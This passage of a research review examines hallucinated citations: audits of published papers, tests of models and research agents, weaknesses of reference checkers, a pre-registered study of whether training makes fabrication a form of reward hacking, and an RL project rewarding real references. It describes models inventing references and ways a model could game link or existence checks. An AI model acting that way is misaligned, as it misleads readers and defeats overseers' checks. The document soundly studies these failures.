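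*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The company's software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that apparently doesn't exist and 22 cited only genuine works. They could not settle the other 13. The 65 publications are about 1.6% of the sample. If that rate holds for the roughly 7 million publications that appeared that year, more than 110,000 are affected. The true share is probably higher, because the software also assigned some risk to a few hundred publications that nobody checked.

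Xu and colleagues also found a rate of 1.6% for 2025 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security, after checking every flagged reference by hand. Their count includes real works with badly wrong titles, and the average for 2020 to 2024 was already 0.9%. The *Lancet* rate for 2025 is about 0.2% of papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of affected papers rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive.

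### Moderators, reviewers and journals

arXiv moderators reject some submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got past moderation.

Reviewers and editors rarely remove fake references from papers they accept. When Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with the versions that journals later published, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. The comparison leaves out preprints that no journal accepted, so it doesn't measure how many fake references journals stop by rejecting papers. That number could be large. Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that its software flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work, though the company sells this software to publishers.

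By the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works. Other articles, including systematic reviews that inform medical care, had by then cited some of the fabricated works.

Some editors now check for fake references before peer review. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because they contained such references, and she does not let the authors resubmit. She uses plagiarism software to find references that match published bibliographies only partly or in unusual ways, then checks those by hand. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's software. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain invented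 references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions.

Conferences have been stricter. The company GPTZero checked more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, and flagged 9,000 from around 1,000 manuscripts for manual review. The organizers rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference, but would not say how many.

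Editors disagree about whether to retract published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any such paper, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two fakes are incidental to the findings. PLOS, another publisher, does not automatically treat an invented reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, and it leaves that judgment to the author's institution.

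### Models asked for references

Published papers contain only the references that authors left in, so to measure how often models invent references, researchers have to ask the models for some. Xu and colleagues asked each of 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. They requested 375,440 references in total, but their program could extract only 331,809 because some models did not follow the required format.

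It found no close match for 50.3% of the titles. The rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan-A13B. A manual check of 400 rejected references confirmed 392 of the rejections, so false alarms do not explain the high rates. The failure rate was 28% for references dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025. Many of the newest papers probably appeared too late, or in too few places, for the models to have learned them.

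Measured rates of hallucinated references depend heavily on how strict the match must be. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested ten models on 69,557 references in four fields, from structural engineering to AI. It scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a database record and counted scores below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11% to 57%. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduced these to between 9% and 24%, and the overall rate from 42% to 17%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because 71 of 75 checked references with scores between the two thresholds were real.

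Rates also depend on the questions and the matching rule, so a single "fabrication rate" for a model means little without both. Both audits included Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Xu and colleagues could not match 46% of its references, whereas the ten-model audit rejected 34% at its strict threshold and 12% at its looser one.

The ten-model audit also asked questions on the same topics without requesting references. It found no references in the 3,030 answers, and the paper concludes that the request for citations causes the fabrication. However, the audit used a stricter program to find references in these answers, which counted a passage only if it contained at least two of three things: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page number. A sentence such as "Smith (2019) showed this" would not qualify. The models may therefore have mentioned invented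 studies, but they did not volunteer formal references. An overseer who wants to use references to test a model's honesty usually has to ask for them, and the request may change how the model answers.

Asking a model the same question several times can expose some invented references without any database. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real work 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave in two or three. Agreement between models was even more informative, as 96% of references that at least three models gave were real, compared with 17% of those that only one gave. The models seem to reproduce well-known papers consistently and make up the rest differently each time, so this method would reject many real but obscure papers.

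Newer models have replaced most of the models in both audits, and a new generation does not always do better than the last. At the looser threshold, the rate fell from 17% for GPT-4o mini to 9% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 19% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 23% for Haiku 4.5. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 perform.

### Links from research agents

A model that can search the web has less need to invent sources, because it can copy the addresses of pages it finds. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether links from such systems work. It covers ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. Eight are models with a search tool, and two are research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report.

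Real pages disappear, so a link that does not open may once have worked. The study separates dead links from invented ones in two steps:

1. The program requests the page. If the server returns an error or does not respond, the link counts as not opening. The program makes an exception for error 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors.
2. For each link that does not open, the program searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it has no copy, the program classes the link as invented.

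By this rule, 5% to 18% of links did not open, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's research agent had the highest rates on both measures. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the simpler search models. The paper reports that research agents invent a larger share of their links than search models do (10.7% compared with 4.8%), but Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. Because the average covers only two agents, and they differ so much, it is weak evidence about agents in general.

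How a link fails can indicate how the system produced it. Most of the broken links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an outdated search index. None of the broken links from four of OpenAI's search models had archived copies, so all of them were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that those models wrote some addresses without retrieving them. The evidence is limited, since each of the four models produced only about 20 to 35 broken links. But no human author edited these answers, so the errors can be attributed to the model more directly than errors in published papers can.

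The rates of invention that Rao and colleagues report are reasonable estimates, but the true rates could be higher or lower, even though the paper describes its figures as lower bounds. The rule counts a real page as invented if it has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never saved it, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. A temporary server failure can cause the same mistake. The rule can also miss invented links, because some websites show an ordinary page for any address.

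The researchers then turned the rule into a free tool, urlhealth, and tested whether models could use it to correct their own links. Three models answered 435 questions written by experts in many fields. The models had several rounds in which they could check each link with the tool and replace any that failed.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
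|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't account for the links in the last column, which the tool could not classify because the site blocked it, required payment or returned an unusual error. The researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser and found 11% of them dead. If that share holds for each model, another 1% to 2% of its links were broken, so the total share of broken links left after correction was probably between 1% and 3%.

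A model also has to act on the tool's warnings. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in one case for 14 rounds. In the model's final answers, 7.5% of links still did not work.

The test measured whether links opened, not whether the pages supported the claims. A model can pass by replacing a broken link with any page that loads, and the results do not show how often this happened. It can also pass by giving fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question in this test and 46 in the study's main run on the same questions. The two runs used different setups, so the tool may not have caused the drop. Anyone who rewards a model for working links should also check that it still supports the same claims.

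### How checkers fail

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test for programs and models that check references. It contains 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are correct and the rest have one of 14 kinds of error. The researchers tested twelve language models without search tools and a program that only looks up DOIs. The checkers wrongly rejected between 4% and 70% of the correct entries. The DOI program had the fewest false alarms but caught only 22% of the bad entries.

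Incomplete databases cause many false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let some models look up entries in bibliographic databases, the models caught more bad entries, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43%. The models tended to reject an entry as soon as one database lacked it, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend rejecting an entry only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and having a person check the others.

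Recent papers cause a similar problem for models that rely on memory. GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 41% of correct entries in the main test, where most papers date from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of correct entries from 2024 and 2025. Many of the newer papers appeared after its training data ended, and it seems to have treated unfamiliar papers as fake.

An index can also list works that do not exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found one supposed article on detecting tampered computer chips that exists only in such entries. Several papers cite it, but its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal, and the journal's archive does not contain it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their program would probably have passed this one. A fake reference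 becomes more likely to pass such a check as more authors copy it. Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar entries of this kind have multiplied since 2024.

Informal titles again raise the question of how much mismatch to allow. Xu and colleagues found a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR," a much shortened title of a real paper by the same authors. They counted it as invalid but not as invented. The filters in the *Lancet* audit would probably have let it pass. This choice can change which checker ranks first, as it did when Kim and colleagues stopped counting real works with wrong details as fakes.

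The opposite problem is a real title with the wrong authors. Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, so their programs accept such references. Models that judge the whole entry do not do much better. In *HALLMARK*, almost every model had the most trouble with swapped authors and with titles that differed from the real one by a word or two, because spotting these errors requires exact knowledge of the paper.

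When few references are fake, most of a checker's flags can be wrong. If 2% of references are fake, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, only 16% of flags from the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct. At the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, about one flag in 40 would be correct. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references in conference papers, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half (1,301) were real, 490 referred to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid.

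The best results in *HALLMARK* came from a rule-based program that handled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination caught 99% of bad entries and wrongly rejected about 4% of good ones. However, Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, and they warn that it would probably do worse on other material.

### The model's error and the author's

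An invented reference usually ends up in a published paper because something produced it and nobody looked it up. An audit of papers counts only the invented references that were missed, so it cannot show how often models invent them. In the direct tests, models invented a large share of the references they gave, while less than 2% of the references in each archive were invented. Authors find most references without a model and presumably remove some of the ones that models invent. As with court filings, the number of invented references can rise with AI use even while the models improve.

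In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted copying bibliography entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 who used AI had cited papers it suggested without reading them. Zhao and colleagues found that before 2023, senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% less than senior authors on similar papers, but this gap had largely closed by 2025. Larger teams had lower rates of invented references, perhaps because more people read the reference list.

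An author who cites an invented reference may still have read a real source. Some authors ask a model only to format their reference list, and it may reword titles or change DOIs without their noticing. In one case described in *Nature*, a paper in a dental journal cited a garbled version of a real preprint. One author said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting, although the team had verified the references.

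Other bad references did not come from language models. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT was available, that cites a non-existent talk from a 2021 conference. They also found the same wrong title for a well-known AI paper in 16 other papers, and traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. Some fabricated references may be deliberate. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a group of 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references. The *Lancet* auditors considered this a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit could not determine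 what caused the fabrications.

Some evidence suggests that papers with fake references tend to have other faults. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fake references of those they accepted, although the moderators were mostly judging other things. As in court filings, a failed check is a reason to read the rest closely. It is a weaker reason to reject the paper outright, since most of the fake references were in accepted manuscripts, and 91% of affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two.

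A model can also influence references that pass an existence check. Zhao and colleagues looked at the real references in papers that also contained non-existent ones. These real references were more likely than those in similar papers to cite authors who were already prolific and widely cited. The invented references that named real researchers had the same bias, so a model had probably suggested some of the real references too. An existence check would not flag these, even if the paper's author had never read the cited work.

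## A test of whether training teaches models to invent references

The audits show that models invent references, but not why. A model may be unable to recall the right source and write a plausible one instead. Or training may have rewarded answers that look sourced, which would be a case of reward hacking. Whoever rates answers during training may not look up the references, and then an invented reference seems as good as a real one. If models invent references because they can't recall real ones, larger models and search tools should solve most of the problem. If the reward is the cause, developers need to change what training rewards.

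Naboulsi ran four experiments to try to tell these explanations apart. Naboulsi pre-registered the study in May 2026, publicly filing the predictions and planned analyses before asking any model the questions.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests reward language models for guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

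OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same work, compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

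Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. Suppose the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. A model with probability *p* of being right would then average *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, and the model with a 10% chance of being right would lose eight points on average by guessing.

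The same arithmetic applies to references. If a reward gives one point for a real reference and zero for an invented one or none at all, a model still scores higher on average by guessing than by omitting the reference, even when the existence check is perfect.

The argument also includes inability as a cause. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that has only learned to predict text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of a rarely cited paper are facts of this kind. The argument gives reasons to expect both causes, but it can't show how much each contributes to invented references.

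### Three groups of questions

Naboulsi's 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, with 300 questions for each. Every field has three groups of 100:

- **Well known:** the source exists, and many other works cite it.
- **Obscure:** the source exists, but only 2 to 49 other works cite it.
- **Unanswerable:** no such source exists. Naboulsi searched four indexes and rejected any invented topic that came too close to a real title in wording or meaning.

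Naboulsi designed the obscure group to separate the two explanations. A model probably can't recall an obscure paper and certainly can't recall a nonexistent one, so if inability causes fabrication, models should behave similarly in both groups. But the honest answers differ, because only the obscure questions have a correct reference. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards fabrication, behavior should differ too, and predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure questions, where models have the most incentive to invent a reference.

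The reward explanation only weakly supports that prediction. A rater who never looks anything up gives an invented reference the same credit whether or not a real one exists, so the reward could increase fabrication equally in all three groups.

The main analysis used twelve models, one from each of four training stages in three families. Two families are Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with a recipe called Tülu 3. The third is OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters. The base model in each family has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, preference optimization moves it toward answers that raters preferred, and a final stage produces the released model.

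Each model answered every question four times. One prompt contained only the question, and the others added a request or a remark:

- The citation prompt asked for at least two academic citations.
- The uncertainty prompt told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.
- The length prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources.

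This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. Answers with no citations counted as not fabricated, so a model can get a low fabrication rate by citing nothing.

### Fabrication at each stage of training

On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final models. Each training stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4 on well-known questions. The multiplier was 1.09 times as large on obscure questions (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is consistent with no difference. The data therefore do not support Naboulsi's prediction that the odds would rise more on obscure questions.

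Naboulsi had planned to test 23 models, but the experiment used twelve, which gave it only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After seeing the result, Naboulsi added three models from the original list, under a rule fixed before those three had answered any questions. This raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction from the predicted effect. A steeper rise on obscure questions now looks unlikely, although the study was still too small to meet its own target after correcting for testing several predictions.

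Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when models imitate examples and no rater scores their answers. Preference optimization added a smaller increase, and the final stage added almost nothing. If rewards for looking sourced were the main cause, the largest increase should have come after supervised fine-tuning. But the example answers may have contained many citations, in which case the models learned to cite by imitating them, without any reward.

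Much of the rise comes from models citing more often. The table covers all questions and all four prompts. The last column is the third column divided by the second, which gives roughly the share of answers with citations that included an invented reference.

| Family, base model → final model | Answers with a citation | Answers with an invented reference | Share of citing answers with an invented reference |
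|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13B | 5.3% → 76.3% | 3.3% → 48.9% | 62% → 64% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 21.3% → 80.3% | 9.4% → 52.8% | 44% → 66% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 18.7% → 84.2% | 9.0% → 40.7% | 48% → 48% |

In two of the three families, answers with citations were about as likely to include an invented one before training as after. In the third, that likelihood rose, partly because the final model put more citations in each answer. The comparison is rough, since base and final models may cite sources for different questions. Still, it suggests that training mainly taught these models to give references and didn't make the references much more or less accurate.

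*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It required models to produce a fixed number of computer science references, so that a base model could not avoid errors by citing nothing. When asked for 15 at a time, the base version of Qwen3-30B got 32.5% of the titles right and the version trained to follow instructions got 34.4%. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

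### Changing only the prompt

The second experiment gives the clearest result. It compares answers from the same models under different prompts, so any change must come from the prompt and not from what the models know.

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the trained models (all those past the base stage) from 34.2% to 73.7%. It lowered the rate of the three base models from 9.0% to 0.8%, because under this prompt they mostly stopped citing. Naboulsi later added three more models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% for reasons Naboulsi does not know. The dependable finding is therefore the increase in trained models, since the decrease did not hold for every base model. The base model in Chen and colleagues' pair also comes from the Qwen series, so it may be unusual too.

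The request for citations itself caused the increase, rather than the extra room for citations in a longer answer. In trained models, the length prompt produced a fabrication rate of about 45%, 28 points below the citation prompt.

Part of that difference exists because the citation prompt called for at least two citations, and an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. If each citation has an independent 50% chance of being invented, the chance that an answer contains at least one fake is 50% with one citation and 75% with two. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of the prompt shrank considerably but did not disappear.

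The uncertainty prompt had the opposite effect. Across all twelve models, it cut the fabrication rate from 29% to 8% on obscure questions and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable ones. On well-known questions, the rate fell only from 16% to 11%. The models also gave about half as many citations, and may have withheld some real ones. Even so, a model that can't recall a source evidently doesn't have to invent one. The inability to recall a source explains why a reference is wrong, but not why the model gave one instead of saying that it had none.

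### A judge that never looks anything up

The reward explanation holds only if whatever rates the answers prefers those with more fabrication. Naboulsi built a simple automatic judge to see whether that was plausible. The judge used only four surface features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and the publication venues looked. It did not check whether the references existed. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final model. It scored the final model's answer higher in 86% of the pairs.

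The judge's preference depended mostly on the number of citations. When Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the judge's preference for the final model fell to 52%, close to chance. Of those 904 pairs, 856 were ties. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a naive rater would reward a larger number of citations, but not the claim that convincing details would fool the rater.

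Real raters do not all behave like this judge. In *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of people's votes on answers from models with search tools, users tended to favor answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by researchers, who could open the cited sources. The researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. Because the analysis separates variety from number, the preference for fewer citations may partly reflect a dislike of citing the same few works repeatedly. Among four language models acting as judges, the one built specifically to provide rewards had the strongest preference for fewer citations.

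Whether training rewards the number of citations therefore depends on who or what rates the answers. Naboulsi's study does not identify the reward that shaped the tested models, so it shows only that such a reward is possible. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) does confirm, in a small training run, that a model learns to cite more when its reward counts citations along with jargon and length.

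Earlier evidence that training on human ratings teaches models to mislead people is disputed. Naboulsi calls a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the closest previous result. A 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined one of that paper's settings and traced the reward hacking in the simulation entirely to flaws in the setup. The critique did not repeat the experiments with people, and it still describes the underlying risk as plausible.

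### Looking for fabrication inside the model

The remaining experiment used activation probes to test whether a model's internal states differ between its invented references and its real ones. Naboulsi trained the first probe on about 4,000 true and false statements about general knowledge and science, then applied it to 4,587 citations written by the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

The results use AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen invented citation a higher score for being fake than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

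The truthfulness probe scored 0.947 on general statements that it had not seen in training, but only 0.434 on citations. The citation score is slightly worse than chance, but it falls within the range of 0.398 to 0.625 scored by probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, so the probe had apparently learned nothing useful about citations. A second probe, trained on half of the citations and tested on the other half, scored 0.886. The two halves came from different questions, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing the questions.

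The model's internal states therefore contain information about which references are invented, but a detector trained on general truth and falsehood misses it. Naboulsi also tested whether the second probe was merely detecting hard questions. A probe trained on a rough measure of difficulty scored only 0.522, so difficulty as measured this way does not explain the result.

The internal states might reflect only how familiar the names and titles are, so these results don't show that the model represents a reference as fake. The score of 0.886 also doesn't mean that 89% of the probe's warnings would be right. That share would be lower in a collection with few fakes than in this test, where about half of the citations were invented. The result comes from a compressed copy of one small model because Naboulsi lacked the computing budget for the planned 70-billion-parameter model.

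Chen and colleagues found that such probes are even narrower. They trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in a reference's authors, title, year, venue and DOI. Each scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own part but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others, so a probe that could detect an invented author was nearly useless for detecting an invented title. This suggests that a detector trained on references may not work on a model's other claims, though neither study tested that directly.

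### How mechanical the check was

All these results depend on deciding which references are real, and lookup alone could not do that. It agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample of 50 citations from a pilot study, 44 of which were real. The lookup could also return "unverifiable," which counted as a disagreement if the person had found the work. At least 21 of its 27 disagreements were therefore over real works that it failed to confirm.

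Naboulsi passed the references that the lookup could not confirm to a language model with web search. The combined check agreed with the labels on 96% of the same sample, but calling every reference real would have scored 88%. On a harder second sample, which was drawn from the main study and had more fabrications, the combined check was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every reference real, and it caught 78% of the fabrications.

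More surprisingly, of 20 references in the second sample that the lookup had accepted as real, eight were fabricated. Naboulsi then had the language model re-examine 6,852 accepted references that could affect the results, and the model judged 27% of them to be fabricated. This correction raised the trained models' fabrication rate under the citation prompt from 57.2% to 73.7%. The direction of the main findings did not change, but the rate is imprecise because it depends so much on the checking method.

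The language model was also inconsistent. Partway through the work, the share of references it classified as fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed near that level, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift distorted the comparison between training stages, but tests on the comparison between prompts gave mixed results. The differences between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

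These problems limit how far references can be checked mechanically. Someone has to investigate whenever the search fails or the details conflict, and a language model that searches the web can do much of that work. Chen and colleagues used a similar combination, which agreed with two experts on 93% of 200 labels. But such a check takes more resources than a lookup and makes errors of its own.

The misses matter most if developers use the check as a reward. Some of the fabricated references it missed had the identifier of a different, real work, so a model rewarded for passing this lookup could learn to attach valid identifiers to invented titles.

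The check also did not test whether sources supported the claims. Naboulsi had planned a separate count of misgrounded citations, which cite a real work for a claim it does not support. But the language model doing the checking could only answer "real," "fabricated" or "unverifiable," so the study recorded none. These citations would have been a useful test because a model that makes one has recalled a real source, so inability to recall one is a less convincing explanation for the error.

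### Why following instructions could explain the results

Naboulsi's answer to whether fabrication is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven." The main alternative is now a third explanation, that the models may simply be doing what the prompt asks. Training teaches a model to comply with requests. If someone asks for two citations and the model can recall only one, or none, it can comply only by inventing the rest. This explanation doesn't require training to have rewarded answers for looking sourced.

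Most of the evidence fits the explanation that trained models invent references to comply with requests. This explains why the citation prompt increased fabrication in those models and why permission to be uncertain reduced it. It also explains why the increase began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches models to answer requests, and why the increase was not steepest on obscure questions. The length prompt does not count against this explanation, because it asked for paragraphs without telling the models to cite anything.

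The two explanations overlap, since developers may also reward a model for complying. Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to both, because a model that earns nothing by admitting ignorance can only gain by supplying the references, whether the rater values citations or obedience. Some training may discourage this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave far fewer citations than the other models it tested and had the lowest fabrication rates. It suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident, but it did not test this.

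The results also may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2024, have between 8 and 72 billion parameters and answered without search tools. Most of the evidence comes from only two training recipes. Naboulsi labeled every hand-checked citation without seeing the program's verdicts, but worked alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

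Naboulsi compared finished models and never varied the reward, so adding more models or annotators would not settle whether the reward causes models to invent references. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same requests, with a reward that counts citations for one copy and ignores them for the other. If both copies invented references equally often, compliance with the requests would be enough to explain the behavior. Rewarding only references that exist could reduce fabrication whichever explanation is right, so developers do not need to wait for the result before trying it.

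## Rewarding models for references that exist

A model that loses reward during training whenever it invents a reference may learn to recall real ones, or to leave out those it cannot recall. Goyal tried this in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford course, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and an automatic citation checker. The project is small, with 40 test questions and only one random seed for training, so another run might have turned out differently. It is still worth examining closely because anyone can work out by hand what its reward encourages, and larger experiments that reward true claims have run into some of the same problems.

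### The checker and the reward

The model answered medical questions from memory, without a search tool. Goyal checked its references with a modified version of a free tool that Abbonato presented in *CheckIfExist* (2026). If a reference has a DOI, the program looks up the DOI in Crossref, and the reference fails if the DOI belongs to a work with a different title. If there is no DOI, or the lookup finds nothing, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and authors and scores the closest match. The reference passes if the score is at least 70. An exact title match earns about 67 points, and a year within two years of the correct one adds at least 5, so a reference with the right title can pass even if its authors are entirely wrong.

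On 47 references that Goyal already knew to be real or fake, the checker missed no fakes and had a false alarm rate of about 7.7%. It accepted 35 of them, all real, so at most 12 were fake, too few to show that it rarely misses one. A checker that missed one fake in five would still have a 7% chance of catching all 12.

The reward for an answer with *N* references is

*R* = (valid − 2 × invalid)/*N* − 0.1 × (uncited sentences/all sentences),

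and *R* = −1 if the answer cites nothing. Three invented answers show how it works:

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 real and 2 fake references, every sentence cited | (6 − 4)/8 − 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 real references, 8 of 10 sentences uncited | 2/2 − 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 8 real but irrelevant references, every sentence cited | 8/8 − 0 | 1.0 |

The first answer gives the reader three times as many real sources as the second but gets about a quarter of the reward. Replacing one of eight real references with a fake lowers the reward by 0.375, while leaving sentences uncited can never lower it by more than 0.1, so a model does well by citing only a few references that are very likely to be real. The third answer gets the highest possible reward even though its references are useless, because the formula doesn't include relevance.

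Under this formula, citing raises a model's average reward only if each reference has more than about a one-in-three chance of being real. If that chance is *p*, an answer with references averages *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, apart from the small penalty for uncited sentences, while an answer with none gets −1. Goyal set the −1 to stop the model from escaping the penalty for fake references by leaving out all references, but it is too mild for a weak model. Even after training, fewer than a quarter of the model's references were real and its average reward was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing.

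The model did not learn to leave out references. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes tries, and this model may almost never have written an answer without references. Training could produce this behavior in a longer run, or in a model more inclined to leave references out.

### What training changed

Goyal trained the model with GRPO on up to 1,479 questions about COVID-19, with four answers to each, and tested it at intervals on the 40 other medical questions. The best result came after 750 training steps, when the share of fabricated references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of verified references in the 160 test answers had risen 71%, from 168 to 287.

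The second figure sounds more impressive because it starts from a low base. The trained model gave slightly more references per answer (7.7 compared with 7.2), so the number of fabricated ones fell only from about 6.2 per answer to 5.9. Three out of four references were still fabricated. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters and none of this training, fabricated 68.5% of its references.

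The improvement is probably real, though. Goyal's significance test treats the 160 answers as independent, but they come in groups of four on the same question. Counting by question instead, the average reward rose on 30 of the 40, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. The size of the improvement is less certain because Goyal picked the best of seven trained versions using the same 40 questions, which tends to overstate that version's performance. The other six fabricated between 77.8% and 81.6% of their references.

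Progress stopped at step 750. Goyal continued training with both a shrinking and a constant learning rate, and the reward fell slightly each time. A 3-billion-parameter model peaked at the same step. The declines are small enough to be chance, so "plateau" is a safer description. Goyal ruled out two explanations: that the model had become less cautious in its wording, and that the rewards within each group of answers had become too similar to learn from. It remains possible that the model had stopped trying new kinds of answers, or that it had drifted too far from its original state, damaging its memory of real papers.

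A simpler possibility is that the model had used up most of what it could recall. The 70-billion-parameter model's lower fabrication rate fits this, and so does how quickly models learn rules that require no knowledge of the literature. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes training a model to write peer reviews, partly with a reward for citation numbers that match the reference list and run in order. That reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 within 100 steps. Once a model has learned such a rule, it can satisfy it every time, but it has to remember each real reference separately.

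### Whether the gain was reward hacking

Goyal argues from six checks that the improvement was genuine. Four test for crude tricks. The trained model did not recycle a few safe references, which is the easiest way to exploit an existence check. Its five most common references made up 1.6% of the total, the same share as before training, and none appeared in answers to five or more questions. It also did not repeat references more often within an answer, mismatch the numbers in its text and reference list, or crowd many citations into one sentence.

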